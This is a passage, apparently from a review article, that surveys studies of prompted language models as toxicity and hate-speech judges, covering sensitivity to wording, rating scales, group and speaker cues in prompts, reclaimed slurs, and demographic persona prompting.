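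The one exception shows that a judge can be marked wrong for following its instructions. GPT-4 classified the sentence "He made up a conspiracy theory that was far from the truth" as toxic when it had no guideline, but as non-toxic when given the guideline "It's wrong to take part in violence". The dataset counts the second answer as an error, although the sentence has nothing to do with violence.

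### The same question in different words

The most careful measurement of rephrasing comes from *JudgeSense*, in which Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks that don't involve toxicity. For instance, they asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and then asked whether the same statement was "accurate", requesting a yes or no both times. They also repeated each prompt unchanged, because a judge can give different answers to the same prompt. Claude Haiku gave the same answer to 100% of the repeated factual questions and 95.6% of the reworded ones, so rewording reduced its agreement by 4.4 percentage points.

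Averaged over the judges that were stable enough to measure, the effect of rewording the instruction was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, or about one verdict in 18. It was 4.5 points for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 were far less stable, with an effect of 18.1 points. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced these ratings to "high" or "low", the effect fell to 7.4 points, so most of the extra instability came from having five possible answers. Most of the ratings that changed moved by one step on the scale.

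A toxicity judge would probably show the same pattern, with yes/no verdicts changing less often than scores from 1 to 5. The size of the effect is harder to predict, since on factual questions it ranged from 1.2 points for Gemma 4 to 14 points for Magistral Small. Larger models were not reliably more stable. Among three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, no size was best on every task.

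When Koh and colleagues paraphrased LATTE's definition of toxicity using less common terms, the judge recognised 7.6 percentage points fewer of the toxic examples in Prosocial Dialogue and 3.6 points more of the safe ones, so it became in effect more lenient. On ParaDetox, where the rule is simpler, it recognised 2.4 points more of the toxic examples. Changes to capitalisation, spacing and punctuation shifted these figures by less than three points.

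The labels a judge can choose from also matter, especially for older models that compare the probabilities of particular words. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues varied these words as well as the models. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) considered ten candidates, five for hate speech (such as "sexist", "racist" and "abusive") and five for its absence (such as "normal" and "acceptable"). The choice of words can change what the judge measures. For example, a judge that compares "sexist" with "normal" may give a racist post a low score because neither word fits.

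Early ChatGPT matched crowdworkers' labels more often when the prompt specified the form of the answer. In tests by Li and colleagues, it matched 63% of toxicity labels with the least specific prompt and 75% with one that required a yes or no, largely because it flagged fewer comments. When they asked for a probability instead, the cut-off that best matched the crowdworkers was 0.7 for hateful and offensive comments and 0.9 for toxic ones, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged too many.

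### Rating scales and longer prompts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested how a judge's design affects its toxicity ratings. They combined their ten models with four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail into 120 judges, and compared the judges' scores with ratings from 15 people per sentence. A language model wrote the sentences, and the researchers removed the most toxic ones to protect the raters, so the results may not apply to the most toxic real comments.

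With scores converted to a scale from 1 to 7, changing only the rating scale shifted a judge's average toxicity score by 0.19 points on average and by at most 0.93. Changing the level of detail or the model shifted it by 0.15 points on average, and changing the model shifted it by at most 0.53.

Most of the trouble came from the scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences 0.31 points too high on average, probably because zero looks like the natural score for a neutral sentence. But the researchers treat zero as the midpoint, so it becomes a 4 on the scale from 1 to 7, where a harmless sentence should get a 1. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the average effect of changing scales falls to 0.07 points, and the choice of model and the level of detail both matter more than the choice of scale.

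Finer scales were slightly more accurate. Across toxicity and sentiment ratings, judges using a 0-to-1 or 0-to-100 scale were off by 0.44 points on a typical sentence, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser scales. Koh and colleagues also got their best results with a 0-to-1 scale. This is consistent with the finding that wide scales are less stable under rewording. A judge that moves from 62 to 65 on a 0-to-100 scale has changed its answer, but by much less than one that moves from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale.

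The shortest prompt contained little more than the task and the scale, while the longest also explained each anchor point of the scale, set out principles and a reasoning procedure, and included more examples. The longest prompt reduced the average error in judges' overall toxicity scores from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Much of the gain came from correcting the problem with the −3 to 3 scale. The long prompt added everything at once, so it isn't clear which part helped.

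Vaugrante and Hagendorff nevertheless call the model the main source of variation. For toxicity, this is true of the direction of the error, since some models tend to rate too high and others too low whatever the prompt. But six different models came first in at least one of the 12 combinations of scale and prompt, and GLM-5.3 came first in four and ninth in two. If a comparison uses only one prompt, the model that ranks first may therefore rank near the bottom with another reasonable prompt. Combining three different models reduced the average error by 35%.

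### Prompted models against trained classifiers

*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) compares prompted language models with classifiers trained on labelled comments, which might seem safer if wording matters this much. The TRuST dataset combines nearly 300,000 examples from five datasets, including HateXplain and ToxiGen. Its definition of toxicity covers hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. Six students relabelled 11,498 of the examples for toxicity, the group targeted and the words that made the text toxic. Agreement on toxicity was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.56).

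The researchers trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on about 10,000 of these examples, and trained SpanBERT to find the toxic words. The language models received a list of what counts as toxic. The table gives F1 scores on 982 test examples. "Step by step" means that the prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

| Model | Toxicity | Toxicity, step by step | Toxic words | Toxic words, step by step |
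|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained classifier | 0.79 | – | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 0.79 | – | 0.49 | – |

Atil and colleagues conclude that trained classifiers consistently outperform prompting, but for toxicity the lead is small, and o4-mini matches the best classifier's F1. With 982 examples, sampling error alone could shift accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, more than several of the gaps. The classifiers also learned from the same students who labelled the test set, so they could have learned labelling habits that the prompt didn't describe. The strongest language models tested date from early 2025, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

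Prompting did clearly worse at finding the toxic words. GPT-4o marked too much. It found 79% of the words the students had marked, but only 55% of what it marked was correct. Llama 3.1 70B found 22% of the students' words. Most models did better when the students had marked the whole sentence, which the students did in about a third of cases. A judge can therefore get the verdict right and still highlight the wrong words, which would be a problem for a platform that shows users why it removed their comment.

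Accuracy on toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the model and the group targeted. Some of this spread is noise, because the test set has only seven examples about Arabs, eight about Chinese people and two in the "other gender" category. GPT-4o and Claude did well and badly on much the same groups. They may share weaknesses, but they also judged the same few comments, so a couple of difficult or mislabelled ones would lower both models' scores. Accuracy was also about 20% higher on text GPT-3 had written, which made up 40% of the test set, so the overall scores probably overstate performance on real posts.

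The classifiers in this comparison learned from the data they were tested on, which gave them an advantage over general-purpose classifiers such as Perspective, which scored only 50% accuracy on TRuST. In an earlier test on 10,000 comments, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, also found that language models beat commercial classifiers. GPT-3.5 reached 73% accuracy, and larger models such as GPT-4 were only slightly more accurate.

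### Do reasoning and worked examples help?

Atil and colleagues tested four models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning lowered the toxicity F1 of all four. GPT-4o's recall fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Claude's from 0.83 to 0.67, while their precision rose only slightly. Reasoning mainly made them more reluctant to call a comment toxic. Its effect on finding toxic words was mixed, with the bigger Llama model improving greatly and the smaller one getting much worse.

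Kumar and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt had almost no effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy when it applied the rules of three Reddit communities. Accuracy stayed at 81% in the first, fell from 64% to 62% in the second and rose from 38% to 40% in the third. An update to the model had a much bigger effect. With the prompts unchanged, the share of removed comments that the model caught in a typical community fell from 63% to 40%.

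Current reasoning models reason without being asked, so the more relevant question is how much they should reason. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this only on checking factual answers, where a lower reasoning setting made no difference to accuracy. Judging toxicity depends more on interpretation, so the result may not transfer. The unchanged accuracy also does not show whether the written reasoning is useful to a moderator or faithful to how the model reached its verdict.

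Worked examples are labelled comments placed in the prompt, so a judge that uses them is no longer strictly zero-shot. Atil and colleagues chose up to six training examples similar to the comment being judged. When the models judged toxicity, the examples helped only GPT-4o, and only when there were at least three. When the task was to name the target group, examples helped every model, and a single one raised the smaller Llama model's score from 0.48 to 0.64. Examples may be more useful for naming groups because the categories reflect conventions that a model wouldn't otherwise follow, such as listing Chinese people separately from Asian people.

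Examples can also make up for an unclear instruction. Koh and colleagues found that adding examples improved detection and made the results less sensitive to paraphrasing of the definition. Older models benefited less. The 2021 study tested multilingual models on hate speech detection in five languages and found that the models made little effective use of examples.

### Does the same prompt work in other languages?

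*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) tested several prompting techniques in eight languages other than English, with multilingual models including Llama, Qwen and Aya. No technique was best in every language, and each language often needed its own prompt. A developer who chooses a prompt by testing it on English comments therefore can't assume it will work well in other languages.

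Trained classifiers did better than prompting on most datasets of real posts, but prompting did better on HateCheck-style functional tests. This is probably because classifiers learn the topics, slang and labelling habits of their training data, which helps on similar posts but not on sentences researchers wrote to isolate a particular distinction. The results on real posts are a better guide for a platform with its own labelled comments, while the functional tests show more about how a judge handles negation or quoted abuse.

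Prompting has been much weaker in languages with less training text. *AfriHate* (2025) tested models on hateful and abusive posts in 15 African languages and averaged the results over five prompts. Llama 3.1 70B had a mean macro-F1 of 0.37, with scores ranging from 0.60 in Swahili to 0.26 in Twi. SetFit, a method for training a small classifier on very few examples, also scored 0.37 with no examples but reached 0.53 in the 20-shot setting. A small amount of labelled data may therefore help more than a better prompt in these languages, though this may not hold for newer models.

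Another option is to translate comments into English before classifying them. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech in Urdu, cites earlier work on three South Asian languages in which this worked better than prompting in the original language. However, translation can soften an insult or lose a coded term before the comment reaches the judge.

In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a Qwen model trained on English hate speech data did worse on non-English hate speech tests than the same model without that training. It still recognised non-hateful sentences almost perfectly in every language, so the losses came from missed hate speech, which the false positive rate does not measure.

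## What changes when the prompt says which group is involved?

Besides a definition of hate speech, which is the same for every comment, a prompt can include facts about the particular comment, such as which group it targets or who wrote it. These facts can help the model judge the comment, but they can also push it towards a particular answer.

### One comment, two prompts

A neutral prompt for the comment about hiring might be:

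"Classify this comment as hateful or not hateful: 'We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women.'"

A group-naming prompt for the same comment might be:

"Classify this comment as hateful or not hateful with respect to the victim community women: 'We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women.'"

Naming the group could change the verdict in three ways. It might supply missing context, which matters most for comments like "They should all go back", where it is unclear from the text who "they" are. It might narrow the question, so that the judge looks for stereotypes about women, for example. Or it might suggest that an attack has taken place, since "victim community" presupposes a victim. The table shows what to expect under each mechanism, including for a harmless comment and for a prompt that names the wrong group.

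| Mechanism | Hiring comment, women named | "Two women joined our team on Monday", women named | Hiring comment, Muslims named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Little change, because the comment already mentions women | No change | Little change |
| Narrower question | More likely "hateful" | No change | Less likely "hateful" |
| Suggested attack | More likely "hateful" | More likely "hateful" | More likely "hateful" |

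Suggesting in the prompt that a comment attacks a particular group works like lowering the cut-off for flagging it. Suppose the neutral prompt gives the hiring comment a 0.40 probability of being hateful, and naming a group multiplies every comment's odds by 2.7. The hiring comment rises to 0.64, and a harmless comment that started at 0.30 rises to 0.54, so a judge with a cut-off of 0.5 now flags both. It catches more hate speech but is no better at distinguishing it from harmless comments. To check for real improvement, researchers need to test harmless comments and prompts that name the wrong group, as well as hateful comments with the right group named.

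### The 2023 experiment

*Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* (Roy, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of prompts that name the group involved. The study used GPT-3.5, the related text-davinci-003 and the much smaller Flan-T5-large, all of which are now obsolete. The test sets were 1,924 posts from HateXplain, 2,147 from the Implicit Hate corpus and 2,000 from ToxicSpans, a set of news-site comments in which annotators marked the toxic words.

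The neutral prompt listed the possible labels and asked the model to choose one. Other prompts added the target group, definitions of the labels, or the human rationale (the words or implied statement that annotators gave as the reason for their label). Roy and colleagues also asked the model to give its label and then produce the target or rationale itself. The scores are macro-F1.

| Test set | Model | Neutral | Definitions | Target given | Target asked for | Rationale given | Rationale asked for |
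|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| HateXplain | text-davinci | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| HateXplain | Flan-T5 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Implicit Hate | GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Implicit Hate | text-davinci | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Implicit Hate | Flan-T5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
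| ToxicSpans | GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | – | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| ToxicSpans | text-davinci | 0.71 | 0.72 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ToxicSpans | Flan-T5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | – | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Roy and colleagues report in their abstract that target information improves performance by about 20–30% on average, and rationales by 10–20%. These are relative gains, so GPT-3.5's 33% improvement on HateXplain is a rise of 0.13 in macro-F1.

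The largest gains in the table, on Implicit Hate, come mostly from a change in the test. The corpus has no target labels for explicit hate, so Roy and colleagues removed those posts when they supplied the target, which made the task easier. They adjusted the neutral scores for a fairer comparison, raising them to 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.68 for text-davinci. This reduces the gain to 17% for GPT-3.5 and eliminates it for text-davinci.

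With that correction, supplying the target improved the two OpenAI models by 19% on average. Flan-T5 did worse on both datasets, and including it lowers the average to about 10%. The headline figure probably describes only the OpenAI models, since the abstract in the conference's catalogue mentions just those two and gives the same percentages. The claim about rationales is weaker still, since supplying one improved the score by about 5% on average across the nine combinations of model and dataset, and asking for one improved it by about 3%.

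Roy and colleagues also conclude that combining additions to the prompt doesn't help. This was usually true, but Flan-T5 got its best HateXplain score (0.62) when the prompt included both definitions and targets, even though adding either one alone had lowered its score. A BERT classifier trained on HateXplain still scored higher, at 0.70.

### Does the target give away the answer?

In the Implicit Hate test, the label could be worked out from the target alone. ElSherief and colleagues report that annotators named a target group for each of the 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, but not for the others. Roy and colleagues gave every non-hateful post the target "none" and removed explicit hate. A judge could then score perfectly without reading the posts, by answering "not hate" for "none" and "implicit hate" for anything else. This is called label leakage, because information from the label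 has entered the input.

The models made surprisingly little use of the leak. GPT-3.5 classified 61% of these posts correctly, while answering "not hate" every time would have been correct for 65%. Its most common mistake was still to call harmless posts implicitly hateful. So the leak doesn't prove the gains were fake, but it does mean even a real gain can't be credited to a better understanding of the posts.

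The leak in HateXplain is only partial. Mathew and colleagues asked annotators to select the communities in every post, with "None" as an option, and a community counted if at least two of three annotators chose it. Some normal posts therefore have a community too. But a listed community can still be a strong clue that a post is hateful or offensive. Suppose 90% of hateful or offensive posts and 40% of normal ones have a community (invented figures). In this test set, where 59% of posts are hateful or offensive, a post with a community would then have a 77% chance of being hateful or offensive, and a post without one would have a 20% chance.

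Rationales also leak the label. In HateXplain and ToxicSpans, annotators marked words only in hateful, offensive or toxic posts, so Roy and colleagues supplied the entire text as the "rationale" for harmless ones. A short extract therefore meant that annotators had objected to something. For Implicit Hate, the researchers supplied the annotators' implied statement for implicitly hateful posts and repeated the post for the others.

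A fairer test would tell the model which groups each comment mentions, whether or not the comment attacks them. It would sometimes deliberately name the wrong group, and it would report false positives separately. There seems to be no such published test, nor any repeat of the original target-as-input experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether naming the target helps current models.

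### Supplying the target or asking for it

Asking the judge to identify the targeted group doesn't reveal the label, because the judge has to infer the group from the comment. It is also closer to what a platform could do with new comments. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, however, it had almost no overall benefit. Macro-F1 changed by about −0.01 on average across nine tests, with gains of 0.11 in two and a loss of 0.13 in another. The models named the group after giving the label, so naming it could not directly inform the label. Asking for the group first might work better.

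Asking "Which group does this comment target?" also presupposes a target, so a judge needs to be able to answer "none". *ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian tweets, avoids the problem by asking about targets only when a tweet is already labelled as hateful. Its results therefore can't show whether GPT-5 or a trained Llama 3 model would invent a target for a harmless tweet. Politics is a target in 76% of the hateful tweets, so a model that always answered "politics" would often be right.

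Newer models' ratings vary with the target group even when the prompt does not name it. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate up to 5,990 comments whose targets human annotators had already agreed on. They estimated how readily each model rated comments as more hateful than human ratings of the same comments would predict. All nine did so more readily than the median human rater. After allowing for each model's general strictness, all nine were stricter still about comments targeting Muslims, while most were more lenient about comments targeting gay people. A prompt that suggests an attack would make such judges even stricter, moving them further from human raters. Its effect on false positives could also vary by group, and an average over all groups might hide that variation.

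### What the models got wrong

GPT-3.5 and text-davinci mostly erred by flagging too much. On HateXplain, their most common mistake was to label normal posts offensive, whichever prompt they received. Flan-T5 often labeled hateful and offensive posts in that dataset as normal. On ToxicSpans it usually flagged too much, but when asked to name the target it began to miss toxic comments instead.

To find out what confused the models, Roy and colleagues took posts that all three had misjudged and explained poorly. They used a topic model to group the posts by vocabulary, then named the groups by hand. Because they chose bad cases, the groups show kinds of error but not how common each kind is.

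Harmless posts about race often contained sensitive words. One compared the unemployment rates of Black and white Americans, and all three models called it implicitly hateful. Others complained about racism or expressed pride in being white. In ToxicSpans, the false alarms included political opinions and comments disputing a news story. The hateful posts that models missed contained negations such as "neither" and "nor", unfamiliar slurs, or words with both an innocent and an abusive meaning. Naming the targeted group in the prompt might help with an unfamiliar slur, but it seems less likely to help with the unemployment post, where the mention of Black people probably misled the models.

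### Telling the judge who is speaking

*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the speaker's ethnicity changes a model's verdict. The study used 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, and indicated the speaker's ethnicity in two ways. One version stated it openly, in a frame such as "The Indian person said, '…'". For the other, Llama 3 8B rewrote the sentence in a dialect associated with the group. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the verdict on the original sentence. Each range covers five groups: African-American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean.

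| Model | Ethnicity stated | Rewritten in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |

Larger and newer models were more stable, and in all but the smallest, implying ethnicity through dialect caused more flips than stating it openly. But the open version also turns the statement into a quotation, which could change the verdict by itself, and there was no control such as "The person said, '…'". For GPT-4 Turbo, changing the ethnicity moved the flip rate by only half a percentage point, so the quotation format may explain most of its flips. For Llama 3 8B, the rate was almost twice as high for African-American speakers as for Singaporean ones, a difference the quotation format can't explain.

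The dialect results are harder to interpret because the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. One rewrite into "British" English turned a hateful sentence about shooting children into a suggestion that a "bashing" would sort them out. The judge called the new version not hateful, but the threat was also milder. In 372 of the 15,000 rewrites, the model doing the rewriting refused and returned an apology. If these apologies stayed in the test, a judge would rightly have called them harmless, and the experiment would have counted a flip whenever the original was hateful.

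The direction of the flips is also unclear. In their introduction, Malik and colleagues report more flips among sentences first judged harmless, but in their results they describe hateful verdicts becoming harmless in most models. They also write in the introduction that British speakers had the most flips in most cases, yet stating that the speaker was African-American caused the most flips in all four models. A conference version, *Who Speaks Matters* (2025), replaces "ethnicity" with "linguistic identity" in the title and reports the same main findings.

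Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that language models assigned tweets in African-American English to categories such as hate and abuse more often when the prompt mentioned the dialect. The models seem to have treated the dialect as a sign of hate or abuse. People given the same information tend to become more lenient, presumably because they realise that a word they find rude may be ordinary in that dialect.

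Naming a country in the prompt can be more useful. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) began the prompt with "The following statement was made in" and the name of a country, then compared the model's verdicts with those of annotators from that country. The cue increased agreement for the largest Flan-T5 model in all five countries. GPT-3.5 still agreed more with annotators from the United States, Britain and Australia than with those from South Africa and Singapore. However, the cue gives the place where the statement was made, while the verdicts are compared with those of readers there, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cue works as information about the speaker or as an instruction to judge as a local would.

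### When the speaker should change the verdict

For most of Malik and colleagues' sentences, the speaker's ethnicity should make no difference. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, because members of the targeted group may use them as a sign of pride or friendship. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a test by inserting different LGBTQ+ slurs into 109 tweets by non-binary users. Transgender and non-binary annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, but 82.4% if the author did not.

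The prompts for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral defined harm in a way that mostly applied to outsiders. One version omitted the writer's identity, and another added a line such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." With that line, F1 for harmful posts by group members was 0.39, 0.30 and 0.36 respectively, and only GPT-3.5 clearly improved. Flagging every post would have scored about 0.27, so the models did little more than react to the slurs. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised GPT-3.5 to 0.47 and Llama 2 to 0.53, but Mistral fell to 0.30. The models also performed poorly on posts whose text made the writer's membership clear, for example through the word "us". Even with the identity line, at least 89% of the posts they flagged in this subset were harmless.

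A more recent study, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), asked models whether slurs in 300 posts were reclaimed or derogatory, then added definitions and told the models to assume that each post's author belonged to the group. This improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but reduced it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The effect of identity alone is unknown because the definitions and the author's identity were added together. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

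Chance and Chang added a line to the prompt for ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, stating that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. The model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which closely resembles the effect of raising the cut-off for flagging. F1 for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because the model had been flagging too much. Chance and Chang warn that it may now miss more genuine abuse.

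Knowing whether the speaker belongs to the group doesn't always resolve disagreement among people either. The 300 posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about slurs used against their own communities. When told to assume that the author was a member of the group, the annotators still barely agreed on whether to report a post as hate speech (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.18, compared with 0.15 for an outsider). Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed on 83% of posts by group members, but there were only six annotators, and the researchers removed 88 cases in which one annotator saw harm and another saw none.

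## What happens when the model is told to judge as a member of a group?

Sociodemographic prompting tells the judge to answer as a reader with a given profile would. The argument for it is that majority labels hide the views of smaller groups when annotators disagree. If one annotator in ten is Black and three annotators vote on each comment, Black annotators will make up the majority on only about 3% of comments, so their view will rarely decide a label when it differs from everyone else's. A judge that could answer for each group would make those views visible without the platform having to collect personal data from annotators.

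Telling a model to judge as a member of a group only works if the group's members read comments similarly enough to have a typical answer, and if the model can produce that answer and doesn't substitute a stereotype.

### Early experiments

*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and political stance. One prompt asked how a white woman aged 25 to 34, with a master's degree and liberal views, would rate a text on a scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic".

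Adding profiles often changed the answer. In the most extreme case, a small model called Dolly changed more than 80% of its labels on one dataset. But models that changed more answers didn't become more accurate. The accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, rose from 48% to 51% on the five-level toxicity ratings and from 76% to 79% on Jigsaw's yes/no labels. Its accuracy barely changed on two hate speech datasets. The largest gain for any of the better models was 8 percentage points, on sentiment.

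Even these gains don't show that the models judged as people with those profiles would. Beck and colleagues had each model judge a text under several profiles and took the majority answer, which can improve accuracy by averaging out errors. For five of the seven datasets, including Jigsaw's, they didn't know the annotators' backgrounds and borrowed profiles from another dataset, so the improvement on Jigsaw can't come from imitating the people who labelled it. In a more direct test, the model had to predict one person's toxicity rating from that person's own profile, and InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 43% to 44%.

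Beck and colleagues suggest the more modest use of predicting which texts people will disagree about. If a model's answer changes with the profile, human annotators may well disagree too. The largest Flan-T5 predicted this best, with an average F1 of 0.62. A platform could send such comments to human moderators without assuming that the model had predicted any particular group's judgement correctly.

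Other researchers have used profiles to make labels more varied. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) gave two small models 1,000 short character sketches, such as a retiree in suburban Auckland who holds Sunday barbecues. Each persona labelled 571 posts. Agreement with the human majority varied much more across personas than across 1,000 runs without one, and when the researchers repeated selected personas 30 times, their ranking stayed almost the same. This suggests that the effect isn't random, but the scores could still vary because the personas make different mistakes. One of the two models, Mistral, generally agreed with people less when it had a persona.

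### Would a house number do as well?

Adding a profile also makes the prompt longer and odder, which might change the verdict regardless of the profile's content. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested this with placebos in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet either a real annotator's gender, race, age, occupation and education, or irrelevant details such as a height, a star sign, a house number and a favourite colour. The models rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 3,717 emails for politeness, all from POPQUORN, a dataset that records each annotator's background.

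Real profiles moved GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points on the five-point offensiveness scale, and Claude's by 0.16. The placebos also shifted ratings substantially, sometimes by more than the real profiles did. Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that real profiles have a more systematic effect, because the size of the shift depended on the attribute. GPT-4o's ratings moved by 0.29 points for non-binary profiles, compared with 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women, while no star sign or house number stood out.

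The evidence for this is limited. The non-binary figure is based on 124 ratings, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. They also measured the size of each shift but not its direction, so a large shift could have moved the judge's ratings towards the group's real ratings or away from them. The placebo result does show that the share of changed verdicts, like the 80% for Dolly, is by itself weak evidence that a model is responding to demographics.

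### Measuring the distance to a group

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, measured direction as well as size. They compared the judgments of 23 open-weight models (4 to 70 billion parameters) with human ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite emails are and how intimate tweets are. The offensiveness data again came from POPQUORN, with 12,489 ratings by 251 people.

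The models chose among five options, from A ("not offensive at all") to E ("very offensive"). The researchers recorded the probability of each option and compared this distribution, p, with the distribution of ratings from the relevant group, q. Their measure is the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it would have to travel:

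EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

P₁ is the model's probability for A, P₂ is its probability for A or B, and so on. Q₁ to Q₄ are the same running totals for the human ratings. The largest possible distance is 4, when the judge is certain of A and everyone in the group chose E, or the reverse. Dividing by 4 and subtracting from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

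s(p, q) = 1 − EMD(p, q) / 4

The effect of a profile is the change in this score, measured against the same group's ratings both times:

Δs = s(p with profile, q) − s(p without profile, q)

One comment calls a situation hilarious but sad and says old men should stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men, four women and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rated it.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
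|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Llama, "man" profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Llama, "woman" profile | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

Llama's running totals without a profile are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99, and the men's are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The differences add up to a distance of 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, so s = 1 − 0.97/4 = 0.76. With the "man" profile, the distance falls to 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.35 and s rises to 0.91, so Δs is about 0.15.

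For women, the distance fell only from 1.45 to 1.30, and s rose from 0.64 to 0.67. The women were divided, with two finding the comment harmless and one finding it very offensive, but the "woman" profile made Llama 84% sure that it was harmless. If A counts as 0 and E as 1, the women's average rating was 0.375. Llama's was 0.62 without the profile and 0.05 with it, so its average moved further from the women's even though its score improved slightly. The men's average was also 0.375, so comparing only averages would have hidden the difference between the two groups.

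### Whose ratings does a judge match by default?

Before adding profiles, Occhipinti and colleagues checked which groups the judges already matched. Across the three tasks combined, the judges generally matched White and college-educated annotators best, and they matched men and women almost equally well. Most instruction-tuned models matched the youngest annotators best, which fits Schäfer and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o and Claude were less accurate for older people's offensiveness ratings.

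For instruction-tuned models, the average gap in s between White and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the judge's probability one step further from Black annotators' ratings. Part of the gap arises because some comments were rated by only one Black annotator but several White annotators. A single rating puts the group's whole distribution on one option, which is harder to match than ratings spread over several options. When the researchers repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group, the gaps shrank, but every instruction-tuned model still matched White annotators better than Black annotators.

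The pattern is weaker for offensiveness, the task closest to toxicity. The average gap between White and Black annotators was only 0.023, and three of the 12 instruction-tuned models didn't show it. The education result reversed, with nine of the 12 models best matching people with a high school education or less. It would therefore be wrong to say that toxicity judges in general match college-educated people best.

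Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) give further reason for caution in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*. They compared the judgments of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompted without demographic profiles, with 219,359 human labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Both models agreed more with women in four datasets and more with men in the fifth. They agreed slightly more with Hispanic than with White annotators in one dataset, and less in two others. Only the gap between White and Black annotators was in the same direction in all five.

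Alipour and colleagues then examined what predicts whether a model and an annotator choose the same label. Gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset together explained very little (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means they explain nothing). The figure rose to 0.213 when the analysis also included how divided people were over the comment, how strict the annotator was, how closely the annotator agreed with others of the same gender and ethnicity, and the label itself. Some of this rise was bound to happen, because the added factors all come from the human labels, and an annotator who usually agrees with other people will also tend to agree with any competent judge.

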